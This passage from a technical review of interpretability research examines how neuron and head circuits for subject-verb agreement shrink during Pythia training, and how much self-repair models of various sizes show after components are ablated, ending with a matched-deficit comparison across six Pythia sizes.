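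A poor ranking would inflate k₅₀ by placing useful neurons far down the list. This is a real concern because Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran RelP and EAP-IG on six tasks in five models and found that the two methods' neuron circuits for the same task had an average similarity of only 0.16. In Pythia-1B, however, Yao and colleagues found that 44 of the 50 top neurons at the end of training were the same under RelP and integrated gradients. Under both versions of RelP they compared, the 16 best neurons supplied about a tenth of the necessity that a pool of 1,024 neurons adds to the heads at step 2,000 and about half of it at the end of training, so the work does seem to become more concentrated.

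### Agreement stays while neurons drop out

At step 512, the models still prefer singular verbs whatever the subject. The median accuracy of the ten 410M runs reaches 96.9% by step 2,000 of 143,000 and ends at 91.7%. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both sentences right. Pythia-1B falls from 99.0% to 94.8%, and its final errors all involve a distracting noun whose number differs from the subject's. The median gap of the 410M runs barely changes, from 3.35 to 3.39. Necessity is a share of this gap, so a large change would have made the checkpoints hard to compare.

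The table gives k₅₀ at each checkpoint. The medians are calculated from the ten runs.

| Model | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| 410M, seed 0 | 766 | 152 | 55 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| 410M, seed 1 | 462 | 170 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| 410M, seed 2 | 345 | 153 | 39 | 29 | 23 | 48 |
| 410M, seed 3 | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
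| 410M, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |
| 410M, seed 5 | 477 | 319 | 311 | 178 | 58 | 29 |
| 410M, seed 6 | 569 | 198 | 109 | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| 410M, seed 7 | 473 | 90 | 29 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| 410M, seed 8 | 467 | 114 | 42 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| 410M, seed 9 | 472 | 154 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| 410M median | 472.5 | 153.5 | 51 | 19.5 | 15.5 | 21.5 |

Most of the shrinking happens before step 18,000, in the first eighth of training. After that the runs diverge, and between steps 50,000 and 143,000, k₅₀ falls in six of the 410M runs, mostly by a few neurons, and rises in four. It is therefore doubtful that the circuit keeps shrinking after the early part of training.

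The neurons that remain after the circuit shrinks are mostly ones that were already in it. In Pythia-1B, all 21 neurons at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000. By step 50,000 the count has risen again to 41, including 20 of those 21, so the increase comes almost entirely from neurons joining a stable core. Eighteen of the 21 are also in the final set. In the 410M runs, the neurons present at every checkpoint from step 8,000 onward make up a median of 85% of each run's smallest set.

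The rise from 21 to 41 is also modest, about one step on a scale of powers of two. If neurons far down the ranking each add very little, a slight drop in the core's effect could double the number of neurons needed to reach 50%.

### What the ten seeds add

Nine of the ten 410M runs come from *PolyPythias* and also differ in the order of their training text. They make it easier to tell which features of the Pythia-1B record are typical. The early shrinkage is typical, although the circuit shrank much more slowly in seeds 4 and 5, where k₅₀ was still above 300 at step 8,000.

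The final size varies widely, from 6 to 255, or from 6 to 58 without the two runs that had loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss). The single Pythia-1B run ends at 31, well inside that range, so these figures can't show whether larger models have larger or smaller agreement circuits.

Seeds 3 and 4 are the runs with loss spikes, at about steps 83,000 and 123,000, and *PolyPythias* had identified them as outliers because of their weaker benchmark results. Their agreement circuits grew again at the spikes. Seed 4 lost much of its ability to make verbs agree and relearned it with little training left for the new circuit to shrink. The final circuit had 255 neurons, including only one of the 35 in the earlier circuit.

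In seed 3, the model could still do subject-verb agreement at the end of training, but none of the 12 neurons from step 50,000 were in the final set of 30. As with the head swaps in the 160M model, reserve neurons could explain this, but so could ordinary training, since these models learn agreement from scratch in about 2,000 steps.

### The change of heads in Pythia-1B

Attention heads carry the subject's number from the subject's position to the position where the model predicts the verb. In Pythia-1B, two heads in the last layer, (15,7) and (15,2), carry most of this information at first, and a third head, (13,7), gradually takes over. The table gives each head's score, which is the smaller of its necessity and sufficiency. The last column is the sum of the five highest scores at each checkpoint.

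| Step | (15,7) | (15,2) | (13,7) | Five highest, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | under 4% | 94% |
| 5,000 | 51% | 24% | 12% | 91% |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% | 86% |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% | 89% |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% | 89% |
| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% | 94% |

The change takes tens of thousands of steps, unlike the abrupt loss of a name-mover head that Tigges and colleagues saw in the 160M model. The leading head changes in six of the ten 410M runs. The new leading head is in an earlier layer in three of those runs, a later layer in two and the same layer in one, so the changes have no consistent direction.

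Yao and colleagues used a variant of path patching to find which head a neuron works through. They swapped the neuron's activation twice, once normally and once while holding fixed what one head receives from that position, and attributed the difference in effect to that head. For neurons after the heads, they swapped the head's output and measured how much of the effect disappeared when they restored the neuron's original activation.

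Early in training, most of the important neurons worked through head (15,7). Around the middle of the change, many worked through both heads, and by the end most worked through (13,7). The neurons may have changed very little, which would fit the stable core of neurons. Any head in a later layer can read their output, so changes in the weights of (13,7) could have been enough to redirect the signal.

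### The final circuit

Yao and colleagues built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head by hand for the fully trained Pythia-1B model. Ten neurons at the subject's position respond strongly to plural nouns and stay close to zero for singular nouns and other words. Head (13,7) carries the signal to the last position, where eight neurons in the last two layers influence the choice of verb. Three of them push toward the right verb and five against it.

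The circuit is 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. Yao and colleagues compared it with its whole scope, which is the same head plus all the neurons in the layers and positions from which they had drawn the circuit's 18 neurons. The scope contains about 6,000 times as many neurons, but is only 83% necessary and 88% sufficient. The circuit also works on sentences from Wikipedia, where it is 73% necessary and 82% sufficient. But its sufficiency drops to 42% when an adverb such as "often" comes just before the verb. The model's agreement gap is just as large in those sentences, so the model must use other parts for at least some wordings.

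The five opposing neurons may produce some self-repair without any spare capacity. Ablating all five raises the gap by about 25%. Ablating (13,7) removes the signal that activates them, so they presumably push less against the right verb, like the counterweights in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. But the three supporting neurons lose their signal too, and the net effect is unknown.

### Does a smaller circuit mean a smaller reserve?

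Backups lower measured necessity. Suppose 20 neurons carry 80% of the agreement gap. If nothing responds when an experimenter ablates them, their necessity is 80%. If other parts restore 60% of the loss, it is only 32%, and the experimenter has to ablate more neurons to reach 50%. Roughly,

necessity = share of the gap that the neurons carry × (1 − share of the loss that other parts restore)

A growing reserve would therefore tend to raise k₅₀, but in the median 410M run, k₅₀ fell by a factor of about 20. This suggests that the reserve for this behaviour did not grow much, at least early in training.

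The inference is fairly weak, though, because k₅₀ also falls when the gap becomes concentrated in fewer neurons. Suppose the top 20 neurons carry 30% of the gap early in training and nothing compensates for their loss, so their necessity is 30%. Later they carry 90% and other parts of the model restore 40% of the loss, so their necessity is 54%. If their sufficiency is also high enough, k₅₀ has dropped to 20 or below, even though the reserve has grown from nothing to 40%.

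Because the threshold is 50%, backups could be compensating for much of the damage at the point where the count stops. A set of neurons that carries the entire gap still meets the threshold if other parts of the model restore half of the loss. When ablation halves a gap of 3.5, the right verb is still nearly six times as probable as the wrong one.

With a stricter threshold of 70% instead of 50%, the circuits still shrink overall, but the one in Pythia-1B grows again at the final checkpoint. Yao and colleagues think this is because the model comes to rely more on neurons near the output, which k₇₀ doesn't count. Growing compensation would also increase k₇₀.

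Yao and colleagues' tests don't rule out dormant backups outside the circuit. When they replaced the activations of all the other neurons in the scope with those from sentences whose subject had the opposite number, the gap barely changed (3.54 compared with 3.48). But they left the circuit intact, and a dormant backup would do nothing under those conditions. The RelP ranking also comes from the intact model, so it can miss dormant backups, as Gong and colleagues found with scores for GPT-2 small. And in trimming the circuit from 21 neurons to 18, Yao and colleagues removed the ones whose loss mattered least, a criterion that would also remove backups.

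Comparing the two ablations is more useful. Removing the circuit leaves a gap of 0.76, and removing the whole scope leaves 0.58. Thousands of other neurons in the last two layers were free to respond when the circuit was removed, but all the neurons left in the scope can account for only 0.18, about 5% of the original gap. So these neurons restore very little in the finished model. The comparison is weaker evidence about neurons at the subject's position, since they can no longer act through the ablated head.

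The head scores also show no sign that backup among the heads grew over training. If the heads backed one another up strongly, ablating each one alone would do little damage, and their scores would add up to far less than 100%. In Pythia-1B, the five highest scores add up to 94% both at step 2,000 and at the end of training, with a small dip while the signal moves from one head to another. This is only a rough check, because some heads work through others and the scores combine two measures.

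The 410M results are less clear. The leading head's score falls between step 2,000 and the end of training in eight of the ten runs, from a median of 69% to 54%. This may be because other heads contribute more in the intact model, or because they compensate more when the leading head is removed.

k₅₀ may also depend on which layer the leading head is in. In Pythia-1B and seeds 2 and 9, the leading head is in the last layer at first and in an earlier layer by the end. Apart from the two runs with loss spikes, these are the only models whose k₅₀ ends above its minimum. Almost nothing can respond to the loss of a last-layer head, so moving the function to an earlier layer might allow later layers to act as a reserve. But there are only three such models, and the pattern was found by comparing the tables after the fact. It is equally possible that later layers took on part of the function even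 when no head is removed. Measuring how those layers respond to the loss of the leading head before and after the move would distinguish the two explanations.

### Other circuits followed across checkpoints

Other studies disagree about whether circuits become more concentrated, partly because they count different things. Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, continued the training of four models, including two sizes of GPT-2, on invented biographies. They kept the number of connections in each circuit fixed, so circuit size couldn't change, and measured how evenly importance was distributed:

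entropy = −Σ P(e) log P(e)

P(e) is connection e's share of the circuit's total importance. Four equally important connections have an entropy of log 4, or 1.39 with natural logarithms. If one of them has 97% of the importance and the others have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. In all four models, the circuit's entropy fell quickly at first and more slowly after a turning point.

This result is consistent with the shrinking agreement circuit, but entropy fell while the models were still learning the biographies, whereas the circuit shrank after agreement had been learned. The importance scores also come from the intact model, so they can't detect backup components that become active only when the main ones are removed.

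Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, also found compact circuits, but for working out who does what to whom. These circuits emerged gradually, and 28 components accounted for between 89% and 92% of the measured importance.

Factual recall, by contrast, uses more attention heads as training proceeds. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) examined 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B and the finished model, using prompts such as "In France, the official language is". They traced each prediction back through the network and kept the connections whose contribution exceeded a threshold. The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423, or from 11% to 41% of the total.

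Part of this growth may reflect learning. Accuracy on facts about people didn't reach 80% until the 14th snapshot, and heads that serve different facts all add to the total. Agreement, by contrast, involves a single distinction that the model masters early. Hakimi and colleagues didn't ablate anything, which they regard as an advantage because self-repair can't distort the count. But without ablation, the count can't show whether any of the 423 heads could replace another, and they leave redundancy among heads to future work. Their tracing method doesn't work with Pythia's parallel layers, so it can't give a direct comparison with the agreement circuit.

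Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through training and measured how much of the circuit for one example recurs in at least half of the other examples of the task. This share peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. The parts in use apparently came to depend more on the example, so a circuit averaged over many examples could look smaller even if the model used just as many parts for each one. Li and Subramani also tried to track necessity, but accuracy was close to chance for most of training and the results were hard to interpret.

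*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) measured self-repair itself across training steps, but only during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrow task. As GPT-2 small was fine-tuned on IOI sentences, self-repair after the loss of one name-mover head rose steadily and then shifted abruptly. The study tentatively attributes the rise to a growing number of backup heads, encouraged by dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. But fine-tuning also strengthened the IOI circuit. If the head's direct effect grew at the same rate as self-repair, the network would have restored more of the lost effect in total, but not a larger share of it.

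## Self-repair on ordinary text in models of different sizes

Counting the parts of a circuit gives only indirect evidence of how much a model restores after losing one of them. Two earlier experiments measured this directly in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In both, the rest of the network restored part of the lost direct effect, and some of this repair came from processes that need no spare component. Neither experiment allows a fair comparison between model sizes.

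### Removing whole attention layers

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated whole layers, one at a time, in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. They used resample ablation and averaged over 15 replacements because results varied widely from one replacement to another.

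Removing a layer should lower this logit by at least the layer's direct effect, and by more if later layers depended on its output. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the direct effect. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues compared the direct effect of every later layer with and without the ablation. On one prompt, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect. Many of the late MLP layers had been lowering the logit, which the group called erasure, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

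For the full set of prompts, they added up all these changes:

compensation = sum over later layers of (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

They then fitted a line relating the compensation to the direct effect of the removed layer. The slope of this line is the share of the lost logit that the network restored. It was below 1 for every layer past layer 13. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the network restored about 70%. The fit was best at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance. That percentage measures how closely the compensation followed the line, not how much the network restored. For example, if a layer's direct effect were 1, 2 and 3 on three prompts and the compensation were 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1, the line would explain all of the variance, but the network would have restored only 70% of the loss.

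After ablations early in the network, other attention layers supplied much of the compensation. By layer 22 the MLP layers accounted for more of it, and at layer 23 almost all of it came from weaker erasure. The compensation was therefore most regular at a depth where hardly any of it came from other attention layers.

The 70% figure doesn't apply to the earliest or last few layers. Removing an early layer does a lot of damage, but early layers have almost no direct effect for this measure to compare with that damage. Removing one of the last few layers leaves few later layers to respond.

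This 70% is lower than the nearly 90% that GPT-2 small restores on the IOI task, but the difference could come from the task or the parts removed rather than from model size. One experiment removed a whole layer during factual recall, and the other removed three selected heads on sentences with two names.

### Removing single heads

Removing a whole layer is a large intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on passages from the Pile. Their models included Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B, GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Llama-7B. They used a million tokens for the Pythia and GPT-2 models and fewer for the others. They applied the self-repair formula to the logit of the actual next token, which may not be the one the model ranked first.

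Before comparing logits, the researchers centred them by subtracting the average over the vocabulary. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so such a shift shouldn't count as damage or repair.

On most tokens, a given head contributes very little to the right answer, so an average over all tokens would mostly measure noise. For each head, Rushing and Nanda therefore kept only the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest, or about 20,000 out of a million. The results apply to tokens on which a head contributes a lot to the right answer, not to typical tokens, and they provide little evidence about heads that mainly make tokens less likely. Comparisons between heads are also less exact because each head was tested on its own set of tokens.

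In every model, many heads in the later layers had a smaller effect on the logit than their direct effect would predict. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between heads in the same layer. It occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where attention and the MLP run in parallel, so no attention head or MLP layer can respond to a change in a head's output.

The variation between tokens was larger still. Rushing and Nanda plotted four hand-picked heads of Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens each. For heads (22,11) and (20,6), the network repaired part of the lost direct effect on average, but repair on individual tokens often fell far short of the loss and sometimes exceeded it. Head (20,14) had a substantial direct effect on many tokens, but the change in the logit was not clearly related to that effect, possibly because the network restores nearly everything this head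 contributes.

Rushing and Nanda had suspected that the similar scatter in the Chinchilla results came from removing whole layers, but the scatter remained when only single heads were removed. Any one percentage is therefore a limited measure of self-repair. Two models could both restore 50% on average, but one that restores all of what was lost on half the tokens and nothing on the rest would be much less reliable after damage than one that restores half on every token.

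### Rescaling by the final normalization

When nothing after the head can respond, the remaining repair has to come from the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Let S be this divisor in the intact run and S′ the divisor after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda derive the result for a head in the last layer of a parallel model, in four steps:

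1. The intact logit is the stream's component in the answer direction, divided by S.
2. The ablation changes that component by the amount the head was writing. Divided by the old S, this amount is the change in direct effect.
3. The model now divides everything by S′, so the new logit is (S/S′) × (logit + change in direct effect).
4. Subtracting the old logit gives the total change:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

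Taking away the change in direct effect leaves the self-repair:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + change in direct effect)

Suppose the right token has a logit of 12, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ablation makes the divisor 2% smaller, so that S/S′ is about 1.02. The self-repair is then 0.02 × 11.5 = 0.23, or 46% of the lost 0.5. With a logit of 4, it would be 0.07, or 14%. A small change in the divisor can replace much of a head's contribution because it rescales the whole logit, of which the head supplied only a small part. So if a larger model gives right answers higher logits, the same change in the divisor will produce more measured self-repair, even though the model has no additional parts that could respond.

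The divisor shrinks because heads tend to agree with the rest of the network. Write *rest* for the sum of all the other outputs and *h* for the head's own output. The squared length of the stream is

|rest + h|² = |rest|² + 2 (rest · h) + |h|²

If the replacement h′ comes from unrelated text, it points in no particular direction relative to the rest, and the squared length becomes roughly |rest|² + |h′|². When h and h′ are about equally long, the stream gets shorter whenever rest · h is positive, that is, when the head was writing partly in the same direction as everything else. This is especially likely on the tokens that Rushing and Nanda selected, because when one head strongly promotes the right answer, other components usually do too. The 2% filter therefore favours this kind of repair.

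In a test of head (11,2) in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. This order makes sense, since zero ablation removes the head's output from the residual stream without replacing it.

Rescaling helps the prediction only when the right token is already ahead. With a ratio of 1.02, a lead of 10 logits over a competitor grows by about 0.2, and a deficit of 10 logits grows by the same amount.

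To estimate how much repair comes from rescaling, Rushing and Nanda took the total self-repair on each token and subtracted the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers. They divided the remainder by the ablated head's direct effect, limited the ratio to between 0% and 100%, and averaged it. The averages were around 30% in many layers of most models.

The paper describes this figure as directional, which makes sense given the capping. An average of 30% could mean that rescaling restores 30% of the loss on every token, or that it restores all of the loss or more on 30% of tokens and restores none of it or adds to it on the others. Without the caps, and with all tokens included, the averages were too extreme to interpret. The figure is also a share of the head's direct effect, although the paper sometimes presents it as a share of the self-repair. If the network restores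 60% of a head's direct effect in total and rescaling restores 30%, rescaling accounts for half of the repair.

The size of this effect depends on the intervention. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports that rescaling accounts for at most 4.5% of the response it examined in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its experiments moved one or two neurons toward their values on a matched sentence, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream. The gap between 30% and 4.5% therefore doesn't show that rescaling becomes less important in larger models.

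Researchers can exclude this source of repair from their measurements by holding the divisor fixed. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) does this when computing gradients, because gradients that include the rescaling make a component look less important than it is. A comparison between model sizes should at least report results both with the divisor fixed and with it free to change.

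### Neurons that stop cancelling

In the other mechanism, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure, later neurons that were cancelling part of a signal stop doing so once the signal is gone. This mechanism is also behind the weaker erasure in the Chinchilla model.

The following table compares their example, a 70% cancellation, with two other arrangements. In each case the removed component had been adding 1.

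| Arrangement | Later part before | Later part after | Combined effect, before → after | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup head | 0 | +0.7 | 1 → 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Anti-erasure | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 → 0 | 0.7 |
| Opposition from a shared cause | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.3 → −0.7 | 0 |

The backup head and the anti-erasure neuron get the same score, but only the backup head preserves most of the model's original signal. After anti-erasure, none of the signal remains, and the harm is small only because the intact model made little use of it. In the last row, a third component drives both of the others. The neuron keeps pushing down after the ablation because it never responded to the ablated part.

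If a larger model's late layers cancel more of what its earlier layers write, the model will score higher on self-repair even if it has no more parts that can do one another's work. Researchers therefore can't tell from the formula alone whether redundancy or cancellation grows with size. They also have to look at which components changed and what those components were doing in the intact model.

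Rushing and Nanda did this for head (10,11) in Pythia-160M, which is one layer before the last MLP layer. They took the 2% of tokens on which that MLP layer repaired the most and, for each token, picked the neuron that repaired the most. Most of these neurons had a negative effect before the ablation and a less negative one afterwards. The layer as a whole usually supported the right token, so measuring only the whole layer would have missed the neurons that opposed it.

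A few neurons can account for a lot of the self-repair. When head (30,8) in Llama-7B was ablated, the single most responsive of the layer's 11,008 neurons restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the responsive neurons differ from one prompt to the next. For head (10,11) in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens.

Picking the strongest of several thousand neurons makes the effect look simpler than it is. Many neurons shift slightly after an ablation, some up and some down, and the largest upward shift will be sizeable even if the layer's total hardly changes. Rushing and Nanda point out that the top repairers can together restore more than the whole loss, while other neurons cancel the excess. They estimate that roughly 40% of the neurons in the final layer change by small but non-negligible amounts.

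The Llama-7B results also differ from those for the smaller models. In GPT-2 small and the two Pythia models examined this way, most of the top repairing neurons had a negative direct effect before the ablation. In Llama-7B, only the top one did, so the others must have repaired mainly by adding support. Model size might explain the difference, but the Llama-7B evidence comes from one head in one model from another family.

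Larger models do contain parts that oppose one another, however. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* tested 81 small units, mostly single neurons, in the four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters while they judged statements true or false. When the experimenters gradually weakened the main true-or-false signal, 68 of the units changed their contribution roughly in proportion. Of these, 52 opposed the signal, and did so less as it got weaker. They had no threshold at which they switched on, which is what one would expect if they were always cancelling part of the signal. The count of 52 doesn't show how common such units are, because the experimenters chose candidates whose weights were tied to words like "true" and "false". The study also covers only one task.

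### What the comparison shows about size

The single-head experiments show self-repair in models ranging from a little over 100 million to 7 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to large models. We can't tell from these results whether it gets stronger with model size.

Rushing and Nanda fitted no trend, and even a fit to the three Pythia models would mean little because the middle-sized one, Pythia-410M, has the most heads and layers. Removing one head therefore removes the smallest share of heads in that model and leaves the most layers to respond. Including GPT-2 and Llama would add differences in training text and, for GPT-2 at least, in the order of computation within each layer.

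The damage from removing a head also varies between models. A head in one model may contribute 2 to the logit on its best tokens and a head in another only 0.5, and this difference alone can change the amount of repair. A fair test would remove a similar amount of direct effect for the same task in each model.

Removing the same number of heads from every model can be misleading, as an experiment on induction heads shows. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested several models on random blocks of text that repeat, where a model can predict the second copy from the first. In each model, it mean-ablated the five heads that attended most strongly to the matching place in the first copy. This removed 63.7% of the benefit from the repetition in the most affected model, but only 3.6% in GPT-2 large and 4.7% in GPT-2 medium, the two smallest losses.

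The larger GPT-2 models may look more robust because five heads are a smaller share of their heads, 0.7% in GPT-2 large compared with 3.5% in GPT-2 small. Other induction heads may have worked as before, which would be redundancy without self-repair. The pattern also doesn't extend neatly to other model families. Pythia-2.8B, which is also in the study, is larger than both of these GPT-2 models but doesn't have one of the smallest losses.

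Rushing and Nanda had the impression that networks don't repair the loss of induction heads. This is compatible with the result of the five-head experiment, because Rushing and Nanda looked for later components that change their direct effect after the loss of one head, whereas the five-head experiment measured how much of the ability remained.

### Differences between families

If models of the same size differed greatly in how much they repair, a comparison across families would say little about size. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, reports such a difference between Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. In each model, Xu grouped heads whose attention tended to become focused on the same inputs, then zero-ablated one group of early heads on 2,000 passages of natural text. The comparison uses the ratio

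ratio = |change in the right token's logit| / |change in loss|

where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right token. Xu takes a high ratio as a sign that later parts of the network limit the harm.

| | Pythia-1B | OLMo-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 9, in layers 0 to 3 | 10, in layers 0 and 1 |
| Change in the right token's logit | −3.00 | −4.88 |
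| Change in loss | +0.05 | +1.44 |
| Ratio | about 60 | about 3.4 |
| Accuracy | 27.9% → 21.1% | 27.8% → 10.4% |

The two ratios differ by a factor of about 18, but most of that difference has little to do with repair. The loss can be written out in full:

loss = log (sum of e^logit over all tokens) − logit of the right token

In Pythia-1B, the right token's logit fell by 3.00 while the loss rose by only 0.05, so the first term of the loss must have fallen by 2.95. The scores of the competing tokens therefore dropped almost as much as the score of the right one, and a drop that all tokens share changes no probabilities. The same calculation for OLMo-1B gives a fall of about 3.4. In both models, then, much of the change in the logit was a general shift, and centring the logits would have removed any uniform part of it. Dividing by a loss change of only 0.05 also makes Pythia-1B's ratio very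 large.

The order of the two models also reverses in Xu's other pair of tests, which used synthetic repeated sequences. The reported changes give a ratio of about 0.24 for Pythia-1B and 0.85 for OLMo-1B. Those tests aren't a clean comparison either, because they removed 25 heads from Pythia and 5 from OLMo, but the order should not reverse so easily if the ratio reflects a stable property of the two models.

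On natural text, removing a similar number of early heads hurt OLMo's loss and accuracy more than Pythia's. With one such test per model, this could mean that Pythia compensates better or that the heads removed from OLMo were more important.

The evidence is stronger that model families differ in how much their layers cancel one another. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of intact runs. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of around −0.2 (on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction). The pattern was absent in GPT-2 and Phi, and the study didn't cover Pythia.

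When Patrawala and colleagues intervened on a layer's output, the next layer adjusted the strength of its correction to match. Ablating a layer in one of these model families should therefore make the next layer cancel less, which would count as self-repair if the cancelled part affected the correct token's logit. This can't be the only source of self-repair, since GPT-2 small repairs damage without this kind of cancellation.

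The pattern also develops during training. It was absent from OLMo-7B after 5% of training, had appeared in the middle layers by 21%, and then strengthened and spread to more layers. OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters showed the same progression. If this cancellation contributes to self-repair, these models should restore a larger share of a lost layer's direct effect late in training than early. Testing this would require repeating the same layer ablations at successive checkpoints, with the final divisor held fixed so that rescaling doesn't add to the result.

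## The same damage inflicted on six Pythia sizes

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues made the matched comparison that earlier experiments lacked. They removed about 0.8 logits of direct effect on the IOI task from each of six fully trained Pythia models, ranging from 410M to 12B. The three smallest models restored all of it, the 2.8B model restored 46%, and the two largest restored 32%.

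On this task, self-repair was weaker in the larger models. They do have some backup, since more of their heads respond to the damage and blocking those responses increases the harm. But the responses of the whole network add up to much less than in the smaller models.

### Why removing ten heads from each model is unfair

Gupta and colleagues damaged retrieval heads, which fetch a name from earlier in the sentence. On each prompt, a head scored half a point if its strongest attention from the last position fell on the correct name and the model predicted that name. It got the other half if its strongest attention from the second "John" fell on the first "John". They kept every head that averaged at least 0.1, except copy-suppression heads, and ranked them by direct effect.

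This gave 98 retrieval heads at 410M, 27 at 1B and 389 at 12B. Retrieval heads make up between 21% and 28% of all heads in each of the six models. Their number grows roughly in proportion to the total number of heads, much as the copying circuits did in the smaller Pythia models.

In an early version of the comparison, Gupta and colleagues zero-ablated the top ten retrieval heads in every model. Repair fell from about 80% of the deficit at 410M to about 29% at 12B. But the ten heads had been contributing between 1.3 and 3.7 logits, depending on the model, and the share a network restores can depend on how much it loses. Suppose a network can restore at most 0.6 logits. With that same capacity, it would restore 75% of a 0.8-logit loss but only 20% of a 3-logit loss. Pythia-410M behaves somewhat like this. As the researchers removed its ten heads one by one, one of its main repair mechanisms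 had almost no capacity left by the tenth.

They therefore matched the deficit, in three steps:

1. On 1,000 prompts, zero the retrieval heads in order of rank until the average deficit is close to a target of 0.43, 0.86 or 1.71 logits.
2. If no whole number of heads comes within 10% of the target, scale down the output of the last head instead of zeroing it.
3. Fix these settings, apply them to 2,000 new prompts from the same 30 sentence templates, and measure the deficit again.

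The main results come from the middle target, where the deficits on the new prompts ranged from 0.756 to 0.888 logits. Only the 1.4B model fell outside the 10% tolerance, and only slightly. The intact models also had similar logit differences, between 3.95 and 5.05, so the ablations removed 16% to 21% of the difference in every model.

### From deficit to output harm

The comparison rests on an exact way of accounting for the damage. With a fixed divisor in the final normalization, the direct effects of all components add up to the logit difference, apart from a constant. An ablation changes many of these direct effects, and it changes the divisor too. Gupta and colleagues sort the changes into four quantities:

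- **D**, the deficit, is the direct effect that the ablated heads lose.
- **R**, the release, is the amount that copy-suppression heads give back by suppressing the right answer less.
- **B**, the backup response, is the change in the direct effects of all other heads and MLP layers.
- **N**, the normalization term, is whatever part of the change in the logit difference the direct effects leave unexplained, because the model now uses a different divisor.

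The logit difference therefore changes by −D + R + B + N. The output harm H is the fall in the logit difference, which is the same quantity with the sign reversed:

H = D − R − B − N

The self-repair formula gives D − H, or R + B + N. The equation always holds because N is defined as the remainder. One can still dispute the grouping, for example whether a given head belongs in R or in B.

B has an attention part and an MLP part. At 410M, these are 0.171 and −0.010:

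H = 0.797 − 0.583 − (0.171 − 0.010) − 0.120 = −0.067

The negative result means that the model preferred the right name slightly more after the damage than before. At 12B, with nearly the same deficit, most of the loss reaches the output:

H = 0.851 − 0.076 − (0.071 + 0.073) − 0.049 ≈ 0.58

### Repair at the six sizes

The table gives the average of each quantity in logits. The last column is (D − H) / D, calculated from those averages.

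| Model | Deficit (D) | Release (R) | Attention response | MLP response | Normalization (N) | Output harm (H) | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 46% |
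| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 32% |

The deficits are so similar that comparing the amount restored gives much the same result as comparing the share. The amount falls from 0.86 logits at 410M to 0.27 at 12B. Rescaling by the final normalization doesn't explain the difference between sizes, because the shares without N are 93%, 123%, 100%, 39%, 31% and 26%.

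The drop in the share restored looks more like a step than a steady decline. The share barely changes from 410M to 1.4B, although the number of non-embedding parameters quadruples, and then falls by more than half from 1.4B to 2.8B, where that number only doubles. It falls a little further at 6.9B and stays there.

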